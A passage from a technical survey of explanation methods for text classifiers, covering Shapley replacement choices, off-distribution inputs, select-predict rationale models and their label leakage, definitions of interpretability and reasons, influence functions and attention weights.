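Under marginal replacement, knowing B does not help predict the output. A adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so it gets all the credit. Under conditional replacement, knowing that B is 1 reveals that A is 1 too. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit, 0.25.

Word highlights have this problem when a language model fills the gaps, because this is conditional replacement. Suppose a classifier detects articles about Hong Kong by looking only for the word "Hong". If leave-one-out removes "Hong", the language model will almost always fill the gap before "Kong" with "Hong" again. The classifier's output barely changes, so the only word it uses gets a score close to zero.

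### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, and to measure the effect of one cause, you set it by hand and leave the others alone. Setting B to 1 inside the program does not change A. The two are linked in the world the data came from, but that link does not affect how the program computes its answer.

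Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement, then used marginal replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think marginal replacement should have been the definition, so they consider later efforts to estimate the conditional version more accurately misguided.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional replacement because it breaks the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of 0 for any feature the model does not use. They imagine a fairness audit of a model that is forbidden to use a certain feature and does not use it. Conditional scores could still give that feature substantial credit and lead the auditor to think the model had broken the rule. They also found the problem in a linear model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model used only three, but the other seven also received nonzero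 scores.

The conditional scores in that study were also sensitive to small changes in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated them by averaging the model's output over patients who matched on the known features. Continuous measurements rarely match exactly, and if no two patients share a value, any single measurement identifies the patient and every feature gets the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Their proposed method, Baseline Shapley, avoids the estimation by taking all replacement values from one chosen reference input.

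The case for conditional replacement starts with the unrealistic inputs that marginal replacement creates. To score A and B separately, the marginal version has to run the model on cases where A is 1 and B is 0, which never occur. In medical data, it might combine a toddler's weight with an adult's height. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance because the training data contained nothing like them.

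Giving credit to unused features could mislead Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor, but it can also be useful. For *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with the other features. An auditor looking for proxies could use conditional scores in the same way to detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers left out.

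Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. The first used a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted risk fell much further with marginal scores than with conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model, a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to its average. But it illustrates their point that applicants gain nothing from changing a feature that the lender's model ignores.

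The second experiment was about discovering which genes affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40. They then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. However, marginal scores also did better when the researchers switched to a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

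*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the dispute an "ongoing debate". *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but notes that the necessary distribution is usually unknown and must be approximated. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a compromise that separates what a feature contributes through the model from what it contributes through its links to other features. In the two-copies example, all of B's credit would come from its link to the other copy.

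### Inputs unlike the training data

An off-distribution input is one unlike those a model was trained on, such as a sentence with most of its words masked. Researchers had long worried about testing models on such inputs. One common argument was that if accuracy drops after words are removed, nobody can tell whether the drop comes from losing useful information or from the input being unlike the training data.

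Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this argument too weak, because for one particular trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the words. Their own objection is that readers assume importance scores reflect what the model learned from its training data, when the scores also partly reflect chance. On an off-distribution input, the output depends partly on things the data did not determine, such as the network's random initial weights.

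Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the only word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, which was not in the training data. Suppose the model gives "awful" a 95% probability of being negative. If it happens to give the lone mask 90%, then "awful" gets an importance of 0.05. A second model, trained on the same data from different initial weights, might also give "awful" 95% but give the lone mask 20%, and then "awful" gets an importance of 0.75.

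Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens, using ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models for each of two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so they attributed any difference between the methods to the replacement. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or made the network's attention mechanism ignore the removed positions. Zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. On one dataset, deleting the tokens lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did.

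Filling the gaps with a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. That result is harder to interpret, because accuracy is a poor measure of how natural the filled-in text is. If most of a positive review is missing, a language model may complete it as a fluent negative one. The classifier will then label it negative, which counts as an error even though the new text resembles the classifier's training data.

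### Training on inputs with gaps

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on texts with missing tokens. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the replacement methods almost disappeared.

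The training also changed which explanations looked good. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find small sets of words that would preserve a model's confidence in its prediction. Ordinary models were about 1.5 points more confident with the sets it found than with the full text, while models trained on inputs with gaps were about 15 points less confident even with the best sets. The researchers suggest that ordinary models are easier to push towards extreme confidence when the input is unfamiliar. An ordinary model's high confidence on a few highlighted words may therefore reflect this tendency.

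In these experiments, random search also did better than LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons at finding words that preserved the prediction, with the same number of model runs. LIME estimates each word's average effect rather than searching for one set of words that preserves the prediction. Hase and colleagues designed a more systematic search that did better still.

Their remedy is less useful for explaining a model that is already in use, because it requires retraining, which produces a different model. An explanation of the new model need not hold for the one that made the decision. Hase and colleagues also concede that their training does not fully remove the influence of the random starting weights.

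*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea from the start of training. Its mask-filling model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and trained on texts with anywhere from almost none to almost all of their tokens hidden. The paper calls importance scores faithful if they meet two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much the output will change when someone alters the input, to within a set tolerance.
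- **Validity:** the alterations are of a kind that the model met in training.

Whether scores meet the first condition depends on which alterations count. In Review 2, leave-one-out scores by definition predict the exact effect of deleting any one word. But they predict that deleting both "good" and "nice" will lower the output by 0.2, when it actually falls by 0.9. Shapley values predict a drop of 0.78 for that pair, which is closer, but they wrongly predict a drop of 0.37 when only "nice" is deleted.

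Steerling-8B meets the validity condition when a mask replaces a whole token. But its published importance scores come from integrated gradients, which average over blends of the mask and word embeddings. Training inputs contain only one or the other at each position, so it is less clear that the condition holds for blends.

The model shows that this kind of training is possible at a useful scale. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The paper also finds that interpretability improves as models grow, but all four measures behind that finding concern the concepts the model represents internally, not whether its importance scores for input words become more accurate.

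## Models that select a rationale before predicting

LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values explain a classifier that is already trained, so they have to run it on altered inputs that may be unlike its training data. A select-predict model, such as the one by Lei and colleagues, removes words as part of making its prediction. Its selector (their generator) picks words from the text, and its predictor (their encoder) reads only those words, both in training and in use.

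### Human rationales and model rationales

The word "rationale" first referred to passages that people marked to justify the labels they gave a text. In 2007 Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko trained text classifiers with these "annotator rationales". An annotator who marks a rationale has already judged the text and is looking for words that support the judgement.

In 2016, Lei and colleagues kept the word "rationale", but their model selects words before it predicts rather than after. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against the term, partly because it now covers several things and partly because "rationalization" suggests an intention to justify that may not match what the network does.

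Researchers usually grade a rationale model by how much its selection overlaps with what people marked. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) treats this as a main difference from post hoc methods. Rationale models are designed to produce highlights that people can interpret, while post hoc methods are often designed to score well on mathematical measures of faithfulness.

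### How the selector learns

The model of Lei and colleagues handles a review in four steps:

1. The selector reads the text in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept.
2. It draws a 1 or a 0 for each word according to these probabilities. The resulting list, z, is the mask.
3. The predictor reads only the words marked 1 and outputs a rating.
4. A cost function compares this rating with the reviewer's and adds two penalties.

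```
cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|
```

Here x is the text, y is the correct rating and enc is the predictor. The first penalty counts the kept words. The second counts the places where a kept word stands next to a dropped one, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

Review 2, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", shows how these terms trade off. Let the four-line sentiment program be the predictor, 0.9 the correct rating and λ₁ = 0.01, and ignore punctuation:

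| Words kept | Output | Squared error | Words | Breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| good | 0.6 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| nice | 0.7 | 0.04 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 |
| very good | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| nice, very good | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.09 |

Selecting "very good" gives the lowest total loss. If both penalties are ten times as large, "good" alone has a total loss of 0.39 and "very good" has 0.40, so the model selects only "good". Whether "very" is part of the reason for the score therefore depends on how large the developer makes the penalties.

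Training has to lower the average cost over all masks the selector might draw, and a review of 145 words, the average in the beer data, has 2¹⁴⁵ of them. Backpropagation can't pass through a random draw of 0s and 1s either. Lei and colleagues get around both problems with an identity:

```
∇ E[cost] = E[ cost(z, x, y) × ∇ log p(z | x) ]
```

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so it can be estimated from a few sampled masks. Each training step lowers the probability of the sampled masks in proportion to their loss, so masks with low loss become more likely relative to those with high loss. The predictor trains on the same samples with ordinary gradients.

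### What the beer reviews measured

The main test used reviews from a website where people rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a model could predict the smell rating from remarks about taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings were less correlated. They then tested the model's selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled every sentence with the aspect it described.

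| Aspect | Words selected | Select-predict model | Attention model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13–14% | 96.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 88.4% | 21.6% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.2% | 65.3% | 24.9% |

The percentages in the last three columns are precision, the share of selected words that lie in a sentence with the right label. Precision measures agreement with human annotators and doesn't test faithfulness. For example, when appearance is the right label, the word "the" counts as correct if it comes from a sentence about appearance. A high score also doesn't show how the predictor used the words it received.

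A second test measured how useful the selected words were for finding earlier questions similar to a new one on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. With about 12% of the words in the question, the model scored 54.6 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 53.0 with the full body of the question and 60.0 with the titles people had written for their questions.

### Later versions

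Estimates from a few sampled masks are noisy. In 2019 Jasmijn Bastings, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov replaced them with a differentiable mask. Their model draws random numbers, then computes the mask from them with a smooth formula, so backpropagation can reach the selector. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses a related technique in which the forward pass rounds each mask value to 0 or 1, and the backward pass computes gradients as if there had been no rounding.

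FRESH, which Sarthak Jain and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains its two parts one after the other. It uses importance scores to choose words, then trains a separate predictor on those words. This avoids the difficulty of training two networks together, when each one's mistakes affect the other's training.

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) look for a separate rationale for each class, much as a person might list the pros and cons of a product. For the class "positive", one generator selects words from positive reviews and another from negative reviews. Both are trained to make their selections look as if they came from a positive review, while a third network is trained to tell the two generators' selections apart. The first generator does best by selecting words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative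 ones.

For one positive review of a beer's appearance, the method convincingly selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for the label. As evidence against, it selected "really light body like water", which is about the wrong aspect because it comes from the reviewer's remarks on how the beer felt in the mouth. Overall, the method had higher precision than a model of the type Lei and colleagues built when the aspect was appearance (76.2% against 72.0%), but lower precision when it was aroma (50.3% against 70.5%).

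More recent work mostly changes how these models are trained. Dai and Goebel point out that the selector needs a good predictor to learn from while the predictor needs good selections, a problem that is worst for small networks. They therefore train a small model on the task while also training it to copy a larger model's selection and class probabilities. This made small BERT models more accurate on film reviews and small image models more accurate on photographs. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) trains a transformer classifier that also outputs a rationale. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) judges a candidate rationale by the size of the internal representation it produces in the predictor, rather than by how well the predictor classifies it.

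Dai and Goebel call the selected features faithful because the design guarantees that the predictor uses no other features, even though it remains unclear what the highlight explains.

### Labels hidden in the selection

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that guarantee but argue that a highlight can meet it and still explain nothing. They judge highlights by three uses. In a dispute, someone objects that the model ignored an important passage or drew the wrong conclusion from the passage it selected. In debugging, a developer wants to know which of these two errors occurred. In seeking advice, a person who doesn't know the right answer decides how far to trust the model by whether the highlight looks sensible.

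All three uses assume that the predictor responds to what the selected words mean, but the cost function doesn't require this. Suppose every review begins with "The movie was", and the predictor is a network trained together with the selector. The selector could pass on only "the" when the correct score is 0.9, only "movie" when it is 0.7, only "was" when it is 0.6, and nothing when it is 0. The predictor would learn this code and make no mistakes. For Review 2, selecting "the" would give a cost of 0.03 under the original penalties, lower than the 0.04 for "very good", even though "the" is useless as a rationale.

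*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case with handwritten digits. A method called L2X learned to select a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. One pixel shows almost nothing about a digit's shape, but the predictor can infer from the pixel's position which digit the selector recognised.

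They also prove that the training objective rewards this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and every extra feature adds to the penalty, then the best solution selects at most one feature. Real training may not reach this optimum. A second theorem covers features that determine only which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage might indicate whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. The selector can use the blood test to choose which image to pass to the predictor, and leave the test out of the explanation.

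Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the masks in text models encode the label by training another network to guess a model's decision from the mask alone, without seeing any words. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the network guessed correctly 69.1% of the time on IMDB film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% on news articles (chance is 25%), but did no better than chance on a medical dataset. FRESH, which trains its parts separately, still leaked information about its decisions, less than the model of Lei and colleagues on film reviews (54.2%) but more on the medical data (38.9%, where chance is 33.3%).

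In a further test, the length of the highlighted text and its numbers of capital letters and punctuation marks alone predicted the Lei model's decisions on IMDB 57.8% of the time. The same measures taken from the full reviews predicted them 51.2% of the time.

These results show that the masks carry information about the decision, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, they don't prove that the predictor uses it. The masks could also reveal the class without the selector deliberately encoding it. For example, if disappointed reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end, a selector that just picks out the verdict would produce masks that reveal the class.

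Other studies found stronger signs that predictors learn such codes. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that selected a single hyphen from a negative beer review and classified it correctly. It also reports predictors that did well on the selected words but failed on the complete reviews, which contain more information. The proposed remedy adds a predictor trained on full texts. This predictor stays fixed while the other networks train and checks whether the selected words still carry the meaning of the review.

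*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) did not train the selector to help the predictor, so the selector picked about 10% of each beer review at random. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence about the beer. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had learned accidental patterns in its training set. In a normal select-predict model, the selector would then learn to select more of those patterns.

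One remedy adds an attacker, a network that selects words from a review to make the predictor choose the wrong class. For example, if the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. The predictor is then trained to assign both classes equal probability when it sees such selections. With about 10% of the text selected, this raised the overlap with human rationales from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service, where 100 is a perfect match.

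A more capable network does not necessarily select better rationales. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) notes that select-predict models built from pre-trained language models tend to produce poor ones. Liu, Niu and colleagues report that, for beer appearance, the basic design scored 48.8 with an older recurrent network and 20.0 with BERT. One plausible explanation is that a stronger predictor picks up trivial patterns more easily, so it depends less on the selector finding meaningful words.

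### A selector that decides first

A selector that never uses a code and always picks sensible words could still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classifies it as negative and highlights "disappointed".

In the example, the selector had learned from its training data that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases such as "not disappointed". It had also been trained to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason to dislike a film. So the selector treats the review as negative because of "Iran", but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight therefore suggests that the model mistook a mild complaint for a bad review, when the prediction would be positive if the review said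 "Hawaii" instead of "Iran".

The selector passes on "disappointed" only when it has already classified the review as negative, so within this system the word is as reliable a signal for the predictor as "Iran". The guarantee that the predictor uses the rationale also holds, because "disappointed" was its only input.

This highlight fails in all three uses. Someone who suspects prejudice gets no evidence to use in a dispute. A developer would try to correct how the model handles "disappointed", and a person seeking advice would see a reasonable-looking explanation. Comparing the highlight with human rationales would make it look even better. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" and running the whole system again would expose the problem, but someone who sees only the highlight has no reason to try that.

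Jacovi and Goldberg invented this case, and they do not show how often it happens in trained models. Their argument requires only that the select-predict design doesn't rule it out. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) similarly argues that it is unclear what form of interpretability, if any, these models provide.

### Causal and social attribution

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a gap between two parts of an explanation, a distinction they take from research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution describes the chain of events that led to a decision, and social attribution is the purpose an observer reads into those events. People readily infer purpose. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers of a short animation described moving geometric shapes as having emotions and intentions.

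In a select-predict model, the prediction results from one network hiding part of the text and another classifying the rest. Readers also assume a purpose behind the text left visible, called the highlight. They may take it for a summary, made before the model had an answer and containing what it needed to reach one, or for evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the design guarantees neither reading. The selector may already have computed an answer, so the highlight need not be a neutral summary. It also isn't evidence for an earlier decision, because the model officially decides only after the highlight is selected.

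They illustrate the difference with a long, mixed review of a book holder. One imaginary model highlights only the word "nice" and predicts "positive". Another highlights text that summarizes the review and makes the same prediction. The first highlight is easier to read, but the selector must have weighed the rest of the review to choose "nice", and the highlight shows none of that. The second still doesn't show how the predictor reached its decision, but it makes the division of work between the two networks easier to follow.

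They call an explanation "human-aligned" if the model behaves as the explanation leads readers to assume. They don't think that making highlights more plausible achieves this. Training a model to be convincing rewards it for justifying its decisions, while the reader wants to understand them, and these aims conflict most when the model is wrong.

### Predicting first and checking afterwards

An alternative, predict-select-verify, follows the order a human annotator uses. The predictor classifies the full text. A selector then proposes a highlight, and the predictor runs again on the highlighted words alone. The highlight passes only if the class stays the same.

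This solves part of the problem. The selector can't influence the decision, so it can't pass a hidden answer to the predictor. The highlight also has a definite meaning, which is that these words alone lead the predictor to the same class. Because the prediction uses the complete text, accuracy doesn't suffer, as it often does in select-predict models. In results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, the design of Lei and colleagues made 22% more errors on IMDB than a comparable model that read the full reviews, and FRESH made 15% more.

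That meaning is narrow. If the predictor also classifies "disappointed" on its own as negative, the highlight on "disappointed" passes the check even though it omits "Iran". The claim attached to the highlight is now accurate, since Jacovi and Goldberg say explicitly that a highlight need not include all the evidence. But a user still can't tell from the highlight whether the country's name affected the decision.

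Many highlights of the same text can pass the check. For Review 2, "nice", "good" and "very good" all pass if the sentiment program's output only has to be positive, but a highlight must include "very good" if the output has to be exactly 0.9. The check therefore doesn't specify which sufficient words to show or how closely the outputs must match. Jacovi and Goldberg narrow the choice by contrasting the predicted class with an alternative the user names.

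The check also runs the predictor on fragments, which brings back the problem of off-distribution inputs. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) had this problem with the language model GPT-2 in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. To explain a predicted word, their method gives the model earlier words one at a time, each time choosing the one that most raises the predicted word's probability, until the model makes the same prediction again. But when GPT-2 was given only the word "the", from somewhere other than the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". After further training on texts with missing words, the model made sensible predictions from fragments and did no worse on complete texts. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise include randomly highlighted inputs when they train their predictor. If a model is already in use, one can either run the check on it as it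 is, which is unreliable, or retrain it and explain the retrained model instead.

Jethani and colleagues keep selection first but train the predictor on random subsets of the features, independently of the selector, so that the predictor can't learn the selector's code. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions*, go further and prove when a selection reveals only the values of the selected features: the probability of selecting a set of features must depend only on the values of the features in that set. The selector in the "Iran" example breaks this rule, because replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change whether it selects "disappointed".

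Their method, SUWR, follows the rule by starting with every feature hidden. At each step it decides whether to stop, and which feature to reveal next, using only what it has already revealed. It can't hide a feature again, so if "Iran" influenced the selection, "Iran" has to appear in the highlight. The drawback is that SUWR can't scan a text for its most informative phrase. It has to make its first choice without having read anything, and every word it reveals stays in the highlight, including those that turn out not to matter.

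## What "interpretation", "explanation" and "reason" mean, and the dispute over attention

Researchers often call select-predict models interpretable because anyone can see which words the predictor received. Jacovi and Goldberg object that those words may not explain the prediction. Both sides can be right if "interpretable" and "explained" mean different things, but researchers have never agreed on whether they do. "Reason" has no agreed meaning either. In 2019, these ambiguities led to a public dispute over whether attention weights, a popular kind of importance score, explain a model's predictions.

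### Interpretability and explainability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers praised models as interpretable without saying what the word meant. Lipton sorted the meanings in use into two groups. One is transparency, which means that a person can understand how the model works. The other is post hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model or its predictions without necessarily showing how the model works. Transparency itself has three versions:

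- **Simulatability:** a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example because they can prove that it reaches a unique solution.

A model can have one of these three without the others. We understand well how linear models are trained, but nobody can simulate one with many thousands of features. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age or a weak immune system. He therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026)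 still uses the same three versions and calls interpretability "ill-defined".

The four-line sentiment model is both simulatable and decomposable, but that doesn't settle which words in Review 2 are the reason for its score.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats interpretable models and explanations as competing alternatives. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people in the field can follow, such as a short list of rules. An explanation, in the sense Rudin criticises, is a second model that imitates a black box. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect imitation could replace the original. If it is wrong 10% of the time, users can't tell which explanations to trust.

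An imitation of a model can also match its outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS might have used only those. Conditional Shapley values can similarly give credit to body mass index in a model that never used it. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

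This argument applies to LIME, which fits a second model to imitate the original, but not to gradients, which are computed from the original itself. Rudin objects to saliency maps for a different reason, that they leave too much out. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. The maps showed which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

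Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model instead of a black box. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Avoiding black boxes is less realistic for text and images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though some forms of it can be built into a network without losing accuracy.

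Other authors relate the two words differently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions:

1. Interpretability comes first, and a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default.
2. Explainable models are interpretable by default, but some interpretable models do not yield valid explanations.
3. The two words mean the same thing. This usage is common in surveys and applied work.

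Zhong's own definitions of interpretability and explainability both depend on people. Interpretability is how well an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable. For example, an analyst interprets a model and explains it to a loan applicant, who may interpret the explanation differently than the analyst intended.

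People who work with these methods don't agree on the terms either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 of them, ten in industry and five at universities. Seven said "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Yet ten of the 15 defined explainability as explaining a model's output, regardless of how the model works inside, and ten defined interpretability as understanding the model itself, regardless of its output.

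The majority's distinction is convenient. It treats interpretability as a property of a model, and an explanation as an answer to a question about one of the model's outputs. It is therefore possible to explain an opaque network's output correctly, and a vague question can still go unanswered even when the program is transparent.

### Three senses of "reason"

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reason for an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because he believes Iago's lie that she was unfaithful.

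- The **explanatory reason** is that Othello believed she was unfaithful. This is a fact about him, and it explains what he did.
- The **motivating reason** is her supposed infidelity, which Othello took to count in favour of killing her.
- A **normative reason** would justify the killing, and there is none.

A classifier's output can have an explanatory reason. The network that recognised horse pictures by a source tag returned "horse" because the tag was in the corner. When the picture showed a horse, there was also a normative reason for the label, but it played little part in the output. People who mark a rationale in a review pick out words that justify the label, which are normative reasons, whereas a faithful highlight gives explanatory reasons. Comparing the two can show whether a model relies on good evidence, but only if the highlight is faithful.

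Whether a classifier can have motivating reasons is disputed. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why a machine behaves as it does from reasons for which it acts. For example, oversleeping can explain why someone missed a lecture, but it is not a reason for which they missed it.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that current explanation methods fit neither of two kinds of theory about motivating reasons. The first kind grounds these reasons in an agent's causal states or dispositions, but it is unclear how such states in a black-box model could amount to regarding something as favouring a decision. In the second kind, a reason explanation presents a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, which requires recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff recommends treating the output of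 these methods as causal explanations, and warns that talking about a model's reasons could lead users to rely on the model too much.

Graff's targets include 2022 work by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues on moral responsibility. They consider a person who disagrees with an AI system's recommendation but has to answer for the decision, and they argue that reason explanations suit this situation especially well. An explanation could meet part of this person's need without settling what the system's motives are. For example, a doctor who disagrees with a suggested diagnosis needs to know which considerations support it, and a system can list them even if they were not its motives for suggesting the diagnosis.

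### Reasons outside the input

Sandis also separates two causes of a machine's behaviour, how it was programmed and the surroundings in which it acted. For a trained classifier, the training data largely takes the place of programming, and the input takes the place of the surroundings. Importance scores cover only the input. They don't explain why the sentiment program gives "nice" a score of 0.7, which is because Camburu and colleagues wrote that score into the program. For a trained network, the corresponding explanation is a list of training examples.

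An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training set. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, calculated it for BERT as follows:

```
influence of example i = ∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(example i)
```

L is the loss, which for the test input decreases as the model becomes more confident in its own prediction. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the influence is positive, removing the training example should make the model less confident in that prediction.

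The formula is guaranteed to be accurate only for a simpler class of models than neural networks, so Han and colleagues first checked it by retraining. Removing the 10% of examples with the most positive influence lowered the model's confidence by 6.0 points on film-review sentences and 11.6 points on an inference task. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7 points on the film-review sentences and raised it by 0.1 points on the inference task.

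The inference task asks whether one sentence follows from another. For both tasks, Han and colleagues scored the words of each test input with gradient times input, deleted one word and recalculated which training examples were most influential. This is the share of the top 0.1% that stayed the same:

| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | 65% | 46% |
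| Middle-ranking | 84% | 79% |
| Strongest evidence against it | 76% | 33% |

They expected that deleting the strongest supporting word would change the list most. It did for sentiment, but for inference, deleting the strongest opposing word changed the list more. The inference results come from only 30 test examples, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a second comparison found the same difference between the tasks.

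One inference example suggests why the methods diverged. The model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." In the most influential training examples, the two sentences in each pair shared many words, but they had nothing to do with managers or the passive voice. One pair repeated the sentence "Because you're having fun." The model may therefore have relied on shared words instead of grammar. A separate score for each word cannot express that kind of relation between two sentences.

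Han and colleagues caution that finding such a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it. The method is also slow; ranking 10,000 training examples for one input took about ten minutes on a graphics card. Its disagreement with the word scores doesn't mean that either was wrong, because the word scores describe how the trained model responds to this input, while influence describes which training examples shaped that response.

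A third place to look for the reason is the network's internal computation, but what an analyst finds there can be ambiguous too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. An analyst finds a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". If all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors, the neuron could stand for either "doctor" or "male". The model is biased if the neuron stands for "doctor", but not necessarily if it stands for "male". The analyst can only tell which it is by testing sentences about doctors who aren't men or men who aren't doctors.

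### Attention weights

Attention weights are also part of a network's internal computation, but researchers often display them as importance scores for the input. Most of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute worked in four steps:

1. A BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, produces a list of numbers for each word, called a hidden state. It can contain information from every other word in the text.
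2. A small trained component gives each hidden state a score.
3. A formula turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These are the attention weights.
4. The network averages the hidden states using these weights, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

With h_t for the hidden state at word t and α_t for its weight, the last two steps are:

```
α_t    = exp(score_t) / Σ_k exp(score_k)
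output = σ( θ · Σ_t α_t h_t )
```

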